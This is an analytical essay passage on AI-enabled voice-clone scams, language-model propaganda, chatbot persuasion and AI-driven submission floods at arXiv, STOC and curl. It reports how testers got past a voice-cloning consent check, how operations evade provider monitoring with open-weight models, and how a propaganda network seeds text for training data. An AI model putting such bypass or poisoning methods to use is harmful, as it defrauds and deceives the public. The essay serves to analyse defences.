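Before voice cloning, a stranger could hardly have imitated a private person's voice well enough to fool that person's family. Professional mimics work on famous voices, which they can study for months and which audiences know mainly by a few mannerisms. An ordinary 19-year-old has no catchphrases to copy, and a mimic whose voice is too deep or too old may never sound close enough to convince the teenager's mother. An editor could splice genuine recordings, but only using words the teenager had actually said. Money would not have solved these problems for most targets. Cloning therefore added a real capability, as defined in the opening section, while nudify apps did not add one for still photographs.

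Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that she had answered a call and heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, after which a man demanded a ransom. She had no doubt that the voice was her daughter's, but her daughter was safe on a skiing trip. Nobody has established that the voice was cloned, and frightened parents had been mistaking strangers' sobs for their own children's for years. If it was cloned, the callers imitated her daughter's voice in a way that earlier kidnapping hoaxers could not.

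The main weakness in the capability explanation for such scams is that the old version worked without a good imitation. The effect of cloning is therefore how many more people pay when the voice sounds right, and nobody seems to have measured that. A large sample of recorded scam calls would help, as long as investigators could tell which voices were cloned and which victims had paid.

Cloning also adds work. A caller with a vague voice can dial at random, but a caller with a clone must find a recording of someone, identify a relative and get that relative's number. Suppose a call takes five minutes and this research takes another 25. Each cloned call then takes six times as much labour, so it has to succeed six times as often, or bring in more money, to be worth the trouble. That may explain why scammers still make these calls without cloning. It also suggests that the family-emergency scam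 will change most when software can do the research as well as the voice, which would reduce the labour needed for each call.

### Consent checks and blocked voices

Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice from publicly available audio with each of the six products it tested, and met no real obstacle with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies only asked users to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript required the speaker to read out a statement of consent and made the clone from that recording. Resemble AI asked users to record speech on the spot for the first clone, but the testers got around this by playing an existing recording into the microphone.

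Reading a consent statement aloud takes an honest user half a minute, but a fraudster would have to get the victim's grandson to read it. The check works better if the words are chosen at random just beforehand, so that an old recording can't be used. But a fraudster could clone the voice with one product and use the clone to speak the required sentence to another, and open-weight cloning software that runs at home doesn't ask for consent at all. The check also excludes some of the people who need cloning most, such as Ebert, who could not have read a statement aloud in 2010.

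Identity checks, like the billing details that X collects from Grok's subscribers, make it easier to trace someone who misuses the tool, but they don't show that the speaker agreed to the cloning. Consumer Reports found that several of the products asked for only a name and an email address.

After the Biden robocall, ElevenLabs blocked clones of some leading politicians. This may well prevent a repeat with the same tool, but it does not stop the real novelty, the cloning of private people's voices, because no company can list every grandchild a scammer might imitate.

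### Calling back and slowing payments

In 2018 the FTC advised people who received an emergency call from a supposed relative to hang up and call the relative on a number they knew was correct. This still works against a perfect voice clone, because the scammer can't answer the relative's own phone. Moneywise reports that the FBI and the American Bankers Association also suggest agreeing on a family code word. A code word is less reliable, since a relative in real trouble may forget it.

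Both precautions require a frightened person to do something that feels unkind. A company can spare its staff this by requiring the call-back, so an employee who insists on ringing the finance chief before a transfer is following a rule rather than accusing anyone of lying. At Arup, one call to a known number before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have exposed the fraud.

Banks can also delay payments, and since October 2024 British law has allowed them to do so for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay wouldn't discourage a gang from cloning a voice, but the scam relies on keeping the victim frightened and alone, which is difficult to do for three days. No similar safeguard is possible with a fake nude, which does its harm as soon as someone sees it.

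American figures suggest that even a little time can save a lot of money. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze money on its way to fraudsters. In 2024, according to the FTC, the team acted on 2,651 incidents and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%. In August 2025, a couple buying a home wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers, and the FBI found the full amount still in the recipient's account. These are the favourable cases, in which the victims noticed quickly and the money was still in a bank. The $651.5 million was about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI in 2024.

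Holding payments also delays honest house purchases, and fraudsters can steer victims towards payment methods that no bank will hold. Older Americans who lose money to people posing as relatives or friends most often pay with gift cards. At least $659 million of the $893 million lost in complaints that mention AI involved cryptocurrency. Many victims have to move money out of a bank account before they can buy gift cards or cryptocurrency, so a bank that questions an unusual withdrawal may still have a chance to stop them.

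## Propaganda written by language models

Political propaganda usually has to reach many people before it changes anything, whereas a telephone scam succeeds if it deceives one person. Researchers call a campaign to sway opinion an influence operation when the people behind it hide who they are. Such operations used to need staff to write their posts, comments and articles. A language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT, can now write them on request.

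### What a post costs

How much a language model saves a propagandist depends mostly on wages. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculates the cost of a human-written post as *w*/*L*, where *w* is the writer's hourly wage in dollars and *L* is the number of posts written per hour. Musser uses job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate pay at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore costs between $0.06 and $1.91, with a mean of $0.44.

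Language models also write posts that nobody can use, so Musser assumes that a person checks each one. Let α be how many times faster a person can check a machine-written post than write one from scratch, *p* the share of the model's posts that are good enough, and *IC* the cost of running the model for one post. Checking then costs *w*/(α*L*), and the operation has to generate 1/*p* posts to get one it can use. The model is cheaper than the writer when

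(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*)/*p* < *w*/*L*

If a writer earns $4 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, each post costs $0.40. If checking a language model's post is five times faster than writing one, the check costs $0.08, and running the model adds $0.01. If half the model's posts are unusable, each usable one costs $0.18, less than half the cost of a post written by hand.

Because the model costs so little to run, the condition is roughly that α exceeds 1/*p*. A model that produces a usable post only one time in four still saves money if checking a post is a little more than four times as fast as writing one. Musser varied α from 2 to 10 and found that, on average, the model paid for itself once a quarter of its posts were usable. That range comes from studies of programmers, because there were no measurements for propagandists. If three-quarters of the model's posts were usable, an operation would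 save about $3 million on ten million posts, or about two-thirds of its writing costs. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Musser also estimated how much monitoring by AI companies would hinder propaganda operations. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for propagandists and close their accounts. Each closure might take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time at the operation. If each post carried a 10% chance of detection, operations would do better to write by hand. But they can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If that model is 90% as reliable as the company's, even ideal monitoring of the company's model adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

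The prices in this cost model date from 2023, when a post of about 30 words from GPT-4 cost roughly a quarter of a cent. Language models have since become cheaper, but this barely changes the total, because the reviewer's wages account for $0.16 of the $0.18 that a post costs in the example. Removing the reviewer would save more. Musser thought most campaigns in 2023 would still want one, but some operations may no longer need one, because AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, can check their own drafts. Without the reviewer's wages, the same post costs $0.02.

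Agents can also do work that Musser's model leaves out, such as maintaining fake accounts. Musser warns that maintaining a large network of them often costs more than writing the posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automatically log in to their accounts and manage interactions on several social networks.

Figures for Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 American election, support the same conclusion. A team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. At $0.44 each, writing them would have cost $440 a week, a trivial sum for an organisation whose yearly budget a 2014 press report estimated at $10 million. The team averaged 2.5 items per person per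 week, although Musser's sources suggest that one person can write at least five an hour. Either the count leaves out most of what the team wrote or its members spent most of their time on something else.

Propagandists don't always choose the cheapest method. During the 2010s some analysts predicted a wave of Russian deepfakes, but few appeared for years after the technology existed. AI-made images became common in disinformation only when tools could generate a picture from a written description. Musser infers from this that user-friendliness affects propagandists' choices more than capability does. If so, ease of use matters even to professionals with a budget. But the new tools also made better pictures, which may be part of why propagandists adopted them.

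### A Russian news site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. On September 20, 2023, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite its articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023 to make an unusual comparison of a real operation before and after it adopted AI.

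After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues chose those months because output had dropped sharply over the summer, and using the summer as the baseline would have exaggerated the rise. They can't rule out that other changes inside the operation contributed to it. War also broke out between Israel and Hamas 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish.

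To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and had 880 American adults read them. Readers rated their agreement with the article's main claim from 1 to 5, much as in an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. However, 20 articles on one subject are too few to rule out a small loss of persuasiveness.

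The result is surprising because the operation hadn't been paying anyone to write the older articles. Before September it mostly copied them word for word from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, an American website, and replaced the source's name with its own. Copying an article takes hardly any time, so Musser's comparison between a paid writer and a model doesn't apply. The model gave the operation text that a search engine could not trace to another site, and a wider choice of sources. The operation could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet and have the model add hostility to Ukraine or the Democrats. Some articles went online with the model's notes about the requested slant still attached.

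The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, which may have saved more time than the rewriting did. Wack and colleagues don't know how much any of this cost.

DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The operation had prepared that story carefully, and the thousands of copied or rewritten articles around it mainly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The increase in articles therefore doesn't explain how the site reached a large audience.

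### How far the campaigns reached

Most other operations that use AI seem to have attracted few real readers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine of them in *Cheap Tricks*, written for Graphika, a company that tracks online campaigns. They found that AI had made the campaigns faster and larger, but that the content was often poor, with broken text, stiff artificial presenters and sometimes instructions to the model left in the headlines.

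OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) is about a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. In October 2026 the company reported on a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) describe both operations.

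| Operation | Main uses of AI | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Play (pro-China) | Voice-overs and images for more than 4,500 YouTube videos | 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but little sign of genuine engagement | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy |
| CopyCop (Russia) | Rewriting news for more than 200 websites set up in 2025 | Minimal engagement with its posts, though a French government agency reported very high visibility | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy |
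| Sneer Review (probably China) | Posts, and replies to its own posts | No traction beyond its own accounts | Sadek and Fulde-Hardy |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the fake think tank | Few views; Telegram channels with about 10,000–20,000 followers each | OpenAI |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | Polishing articles and pitches to editors; social media comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; the comments attracted little attention | Antoniuk |
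| Latin American campaign (Russia) | Reports to superiors; some fake leaked documents and audio scripts | Fact-checks, official denials and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament | Antoniuk; NPR |

The Latin American campaign included the widest-reaching operation that OpenAI had come across. The operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operation's success owed little to AI, since a forger could have written to the schools without it. AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russians' work,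 and in some reports to superiors the operatives took credit for events they hadn't caused.

According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns which placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranians tried both, and one outlet that ran their articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, although that doesn't show how many people read the articles. Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled far more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Better writing therefore also helped the Iranians distribute their articles, because editors reject clumsy ones.

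It is hard to tell whether operations that use AI are becoming more effective. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact from 1 to 6. OpenAI put the International Burke Institute at the lower end of category 3, which requires some sign that the message has reached genuine audiences. But the institute hadn't used ChatGPT for its articles, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copies of other people's work.

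All these reviews cover operations that investigators caught, and careless operations are easier to catch. An operation with fluent posts and varied accounts may still be running. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, so it would miss an operation that uses an open-weight model. The poor quality that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe is therefore partly a result of which operations investigators can find.

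Governments and contractors run most of the operations described here, and they wanted to spread propaganda long before they had AI. In the opening example, by contrast, easier tools attracted people with a passing motive. Some of the contractors may be new. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator said that lower costs were letting "a lot more firms" sell such services. Sneer Review's accounts took both pro-China and anti-China positions, which suggests a company with several clients. Investigators look for coordinated accounts, so they would rarely find a bored individual who posts political fakes alone.

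### Why cheaper propaganda may change little

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave a reason to expect such modest results in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI makes disinformation much cheaper to produce, but argue that a propagandist's main expense is getting posts into people's feeds, which cheaper production doesn't reduce. In their summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities".

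Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a picture from 2023 that appeared to show an explosion at the Pentagon. An AI image generator had made it, badly, with fence bars that blurred into each other. The local fire department soon denied the story, but the stock market briefly fell. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an old photograph of a bombing would have worked as well, and that a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes. The picture spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which Twitter had begun to sell, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared it.

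They conclude from this that watermarks and AI detectors address the wrong problem, and that platforms should strengthen fact-checking and their other defences against false stories. They except fake sexual images and cloned-voice scams, which can do harm without being produced at scale or reaching a large audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, also told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not solve the problem of distribution.

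*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that more misinformation increases consumption only if people want more than they can already find. Plenty is available for free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small group of highly active users consumes most of it, and they seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. An extra million articles wouldn't create more such users or give anyone more time to read.

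Simon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to quality. Propagandists could already make their material look more professional, and most people would never see the improvement. AI may also help reliable publishers. Because reliable news has a far larger audience, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for AI to favor misinformation overall.

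The 2016 Russian operation fits both arguments. An estimated 126 million people on Facebook may have seen its content. But *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the operation a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread distrust.

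If Kapoor, Narayanan and Simon's team are right, step 5 of the opening argument fails for much political propaganda, because making it easier to produce can bring many more items but almost no extra harm. The case is strongest for fake articles and posts aimed at the general public in rich democracies, which is where Simon and colleagues say most of their evidence comes from. They can't rule out larger effects in countries with weaker news media. Even where the average effect is small, a few thousand people who read nothing but fabrications may matter a great deal if some of them become violent.

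### Persuasion by conversation

One reply is that a language model, unlike an article, can answer the reader's objections. Human campaigners do this on doorsteps, but only with one household at a time.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how much conversations with language models shift political opinions, using 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. A conversation with one model shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and a newer model's conversations shifted them 52% more than its messages. About two-fifths of the shift from the first model's conversations remained a month later.

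Tailoring the argument to the person made it only slightly more persuasive, increasing the effect by 0.43 percentage points on average. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and others also learned from information about age, politics and other characteristics, but no version added more than one point. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence helped much more, increasing the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, though this would probably not deter propagandists from using them.

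Persuasion didn't require an expensive model either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This increased its effect from about six points to nine, matching a far larger commercial model. A propaganda operation could therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a company monitoring its use.

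The participants were paid volunteers, however, and a campaign has to find people willing to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of finding them in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two experiments with 10,417 people, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat with the bot, which led to 55 conversations at $3.63 each. Running the model added about $0.05 per conversation, so a free model would have reduced the total cost by just over 1%.

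Replacing a human with the model saves somewhat more. Conversations in Hackenburg's study lasted nine minutes on average, so a human paid the $4 hourly wage in Musser's example would cost $0.60 per conversation. Recruitment adds $3.63, bringing the total to $4.23 with a human and $3.68 with the model, a saving of 13%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how the campaign recruits people, and $100 with ordinary video advertisements. This comparison favours the chatbot because they assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1% of the effect it had in their experiment, the lowest guess from 12 experts, and made no such reduction for the chatbot. The experts' median guess was 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter. The chatbot was also hard to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw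 one of the advertisements, only 73 wrote two or more messages.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power would gain about three points. That gain would do little to lower the cost of recruitment, which is the larger expense. Recruitment will matter less if people already spend hours talking to a chatbot whose controller wants to influence them, but a foreign propagandist would first have to gain control of the chatbot.

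### Small audiences and fake crowds

Language models may matter more for propaganda aimed at small audiences. Paying someone to write in a minor language or for a single town makes little sense if only a few thousand people will read the result. CopyCop has set up fake fact-checking organisations that publish in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Fabricated local stories may also be challenged less often in places with few journalists. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still found little engagement with CopyCop's posts, so easier production seems so far to have increased the number of targets more than the number of readers.

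Harassment doesn't need a wide audience. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of AI-run accounts could send a single politician or journalist varied, personal abuse that looks spontaneous, and the victim will read at least some of it. In this respect, such propaganda is more like a fake nude than a fake news story, so the distribution argument offers little comfort.

Fake accounts can also imitate a crowd. People tend to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times, and they consider other people's opinions. Campaigns have long exploited both habits by posting the same message from many accounts, but identical wording makes them easy to detect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when a model rewords the message for each account. The Sneer Review campaign wrote both posts and the comments beneath them. KPBS (2025)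 reported that OpenAI thought this was meant to create "a false impression of organic engagement". The accounts still failed to attract genuine users.

More recent work examines agents that could run such a crowd with little human help. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents on a simulated social network promoted a candidate and a shared hashtag. The more information the agents had about their operation, the more they coordinated, without a human directing them. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates the public as well as the propagandists. It runs the simulation with and without the propagandists to measure how far they move opinion towards their goal. This isolates the campaign's effect on simulated people, but real users may scroll past the posts.

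Agents could weaken the distribution argument in another way. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that on TikTok and similar platforms, software chooses what people see based on how they respond to it, and who posted it matters little. An unknown account can therefore sometimes reach millions without buying followers. Suppose one video in 1,000 takes off. An operation that makes 100 videos will probably have no success, whereas one that makes 10,000 can expect ten. The number of videos an operation can make then limits its reach, so cheaper production would increase distribution too. Shadow Play's 120 million views, roughly 27,000 per video, are weak evidence of this, because the lack of genuine comments makes it doubtful that the audience was real.

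Some propaganda may not be meant for human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. If a false story gets into the training data, a chatbot may later repeat it to someone who has never heard of the network. Limited human attention doesn't prevent this, and publishing in large volume could help. How often it works is unclear, because developers filter their data and a website's articles can be in the training data without changing a model's answers.

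## Limits on submissions at arXiv and STOC

The moderators of a scientific archive can't ignore submissions the way people can scroll past propaganda, and neither can a conference committee or a programmer who has promised to check every report of a security flaw. Language models have given all of them much more to read. Even when the author is honest and the paper is correct, somebody has to spend hours finding that out.

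### How the writer's effort saved the reader's time

Many conferences and employers let anyone apply for free. They could afford to because an application took so much work that few people sent one without a fair chance of success. Roughly, an author submits a paper when

*a* × *v* > *e*

where *a* is the chance of acceptance, *v* is what acceptance is worth to the author and *e* is the effort of writing the paper. Suppose acceptance is worth 200 hours of work. Submitting a good paper with a 25% chance is then worth 50 hours, and submitting a poor one with a 1% chance is worth two. If a paper takes 40 hours to write, authors send only the good ones, but if it takes one hour, they send both. When ten poor papers arrive for every good one and each takes five hours to review, reviewers spend 55 hours on finding one good paper instead of five.

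So the author used to do part of the reviewer's sorting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, theoretical computer scientists typically moderated themselves in this way because they knew how high the conference's standard was. (STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the field's leading conferences.)

Readers can also learn something about a writer from the effort put into a text. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, and scored how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers would pay considerably more to hire someone who had sent a tailored application before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired the ablest fifth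 of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The simulation is an extreme case, since real applications probably still reveal something about applicants and employers can look at past reviews instead. But employers can lose useful information even if none of these applicants lies. Letters were an imperfect guide before AI too, because they partly measured how well someone wrote English. Some of those who gain from AI are probably good workers whose letters used to hurt their chances.

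### Two papers a month

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before other experts have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. That limit was a side effect of the work of writing, and arXiv has now replaced it with a deliberate one. Since October 1, 2026, each submitter may send up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

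arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending large numbers of poor papers and using up the moderators' time. If he is right, a limit per person makes sense, because it affects those authors and hardly anyone else.

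In October, the first month of the limit, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit could still have kept papers out, because the total also depends on how many people submit. Suppose 30,000 people sent one paper each in September and 1,000 people sent ten each, for a total of 40,000. The limit then cuts the second group's papers from 10,000 to 2,000. If 10,000 more people send one paper each in October, the total rises to 42,000, even though the limit has kept out 8,000 papers.

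October is also usually busier than September. In 2024, submissions rose by about a sixth from September to October, whereas in 2026 they rose by 4%. This is slight evidence that the limit slowed growth, but a single pair of months could easily mislead.

Some authors can easily avoid the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person submitting a paper, not to all its authors, so a large collaboration can have different members submit its papers. Ten colleagues can submit 20 papers a month between them, while someone who works alone can submit two. To judge the limit, arXiv would have to compare how many papers each person submitted before and after it, how many of those the moderators rejected, and how long good papers waited. It doesn't seem to have published those figures.

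### Five papers and a video

STOC's committee worries about authors who submit a correct result they can't explain. AI tools now make progress on important open problems, so someone can submit a correct paper without understanding the problem or knowing why it matters. A reviewer can check the proof, but the conference is also meant for researchers to meet and question each other, which doesn't work if the speaker can't answer.

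For the 2027 conference, the committee adopted several rules that it describes as experiments. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Reviewers can see authors' names, and the organisers publish every submission, which should discourage unfinished drafts. Authors and reviewers may use language models but should disclose how. The original call for papers required authors to post their work on arXiv first, which would have been difficult for someone with five papers once arXiv allowed only two a month.

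Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors prepare the slides with AI but require a human author to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos. Watching all of them once would take about 700 hours, so the committee expects to use them mainly when it suspects that the authors don't understand their paper.

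STOC's public list for 2027 showed 1,665 papers just after the November 2 deadline, compared with about 800 submissions to each of the two previous conferences. Some may since have dropped out, because the committee treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors did not upload a video by November 16.

As with arXiv, the rise in submissions can't show whether the rules worked. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without any measures. STOC's submissions doubled, while those to two other theory conferences had risen by 50% and 66%, but AI tools were improving quickly and STOC's deadline may have come later. If the public list shows far more authors with exactly five papers than with four, the limit probably held some of them back.

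A limit only keeps submissions down if many people would otherwise exceed it. The machine-learning conference ICLR set a maximum of 20 papers per author for 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than that the year before. Submissions tripled from about 20,000 to 60,000. The organisers admit that 20 is far more than most people could contribute to meaningfully, and say they chose a high number to protect junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins.

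### curl and the reports that turned out to be right

curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. For more than six years its developers ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a team of seven that received three or four reports a week and took from hours to several days to assess each one.

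During 2025 many people sent curl detailed reports of flaws that did not exist. The share of reports the team could confirm fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to the Russian-language article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). At 15%, the team had to assess about seven reports to find one real flaw, and at 5%, 20. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

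At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying bounties. In a notice quoted by TechRadar, it said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. In the formula above, ending the bounty lowered *v* instead of raising *e*. The number of invented reports fell, and Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that it stayed low. But AI tools were also getting much better at finding real flaws, so the decline can't be due only to the end of the bounty.

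The curl team then received a flood of mostly accurate reports and was so overloaded that it took no security reports in July. In one bad week in October it received about ten a day, roughly 20 times the rate of the year before. On November 5 a scanning service that curl had joined sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email and rated 44 of them low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). People who dislike AI kept advising Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this "*cannot be done*", because the flaws are real and leaving them unrepaired would endanger curl's users.

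The reports are useful and involve no deception. But finding flaws has become much faster, while assessing each report still takes hours or days. If the team can keep up, users should end up with a safer program.

To share the work of assessing reports, the project has asked people since October 26 to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of past reports fell below the threshold for private handling. To slow the flow of work, the project also lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI.

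### A price in computing time

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor addressed a similar imbalance in 1992, when junk email was still a minor nuisance. Sending an email cost almost nothing, but somebody had to read or delete it. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, they proposed that the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the date, so a sender can't reuse an old answer. In one version, the computer must find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. This takes many multiplications, but the recipient's computer can check the answer with just one.

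If each puzzle takes ten seconds, someone who sends 30 emails a day uses five minutes of computing time and probably doesn't notice. A computer running all day can send only 8,640. In 1997 Adam Back independently proposed a similar scheme, Hashcash. Some email programs came to support it, but it was never widely used.

One reason was that spammers don't have to use their own computers. With 10,000 hijacked machines, a spammer could still send 86 million emails a day and leave the machines' owners to pay for the electricity. Laurie and Clayton concluded in 2004 that a puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. Computers also differ in speed, so a puzzle that took ten seconds on a new machine might take minutes on an old one. Mailing lists would have needed an exemption. As long as most honest email came without a solved puzzle, recipients couldn't reject email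 that lacked one, so senders had little reason to adopt the scheme, whereas spam filters worked without everyone having to change at once.

A computing puzzle would help arXiv or STOC even less, because having an AI model write a paper already takes far more computation than solving the puzzle would. A useful obstacle has to use up something that AI doesn't easily supply.

### Comparing the obstacles

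| Obstacle | Deters most | How people get round it | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on numbers | People who send many items | Sharing submissions among co-authors; opening extra accounts | Prolific authors, especially those who work alone |
| Fee for each item | People who expect little from each one | Paying, if the reward is large enough | People with little money |
| Identity or endorsement | People with a reputation to lose | False accounts; adding an established author who did no work | Newcomers without contacts |
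| Task that is hard to fake | People who don't understand what they are submitting | Rehearsing an explanation that AI wrote | People who find the task hard for other reasons |

Like the iPhone's passcode delays, a submission limit has no effect on people who each make one attempt. But it gives authors who reach the limit a reason to hold back weak papers, because each one takes the place of a better paper.

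A fee charged for each submission, unlike X's monthly charge for Grok, also affects first-time submitters. Organisers could return it when a submission proves worthwhile. If the fee were $50, someone whose reports are right 5% of the time would lose an average of $47.50 per report, while an expert who is right 60% of the time would lose $20. But the expert is doing the project a favour, and may prefer not to report the flaw at all.

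Since May, arXiv has suspended authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier (2026)). In *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026), experts doubted that anyone could enforce this on a large scale. The rule also catches only careless authors, since someone who checks the references can still send a paper that nobody needs. As curl's bans showed, a suspension does little to stop a person who can return under another name. arXiv has made that harder since January by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

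STOC's video is aimed most directly at the problem its committee describes. An author who understands a paper can prepare to explain it in an evening, but one who doesn't has to learn the subject or bluff for 20 minutes. Still, AI can write a good lecture, and nobody can interrupt a recording. A short live conversation would be harder to fake, but holding one for each of 1,665 papers would take a great deal of the reviewers' time.

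The other way to restore the balance is to make papers easier to review. STOC allows its reviewers to use AI, which doesn't breach confidentiality because the papers are public. ICLR's organisers distinguish between checking whether a paper is correct and judging whether it matters. Software can do much of the checking, especially for proofs that a computer can verify, but reviewers still have to decide which correct results deserve a place at the conference.

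### Who pays for the limits

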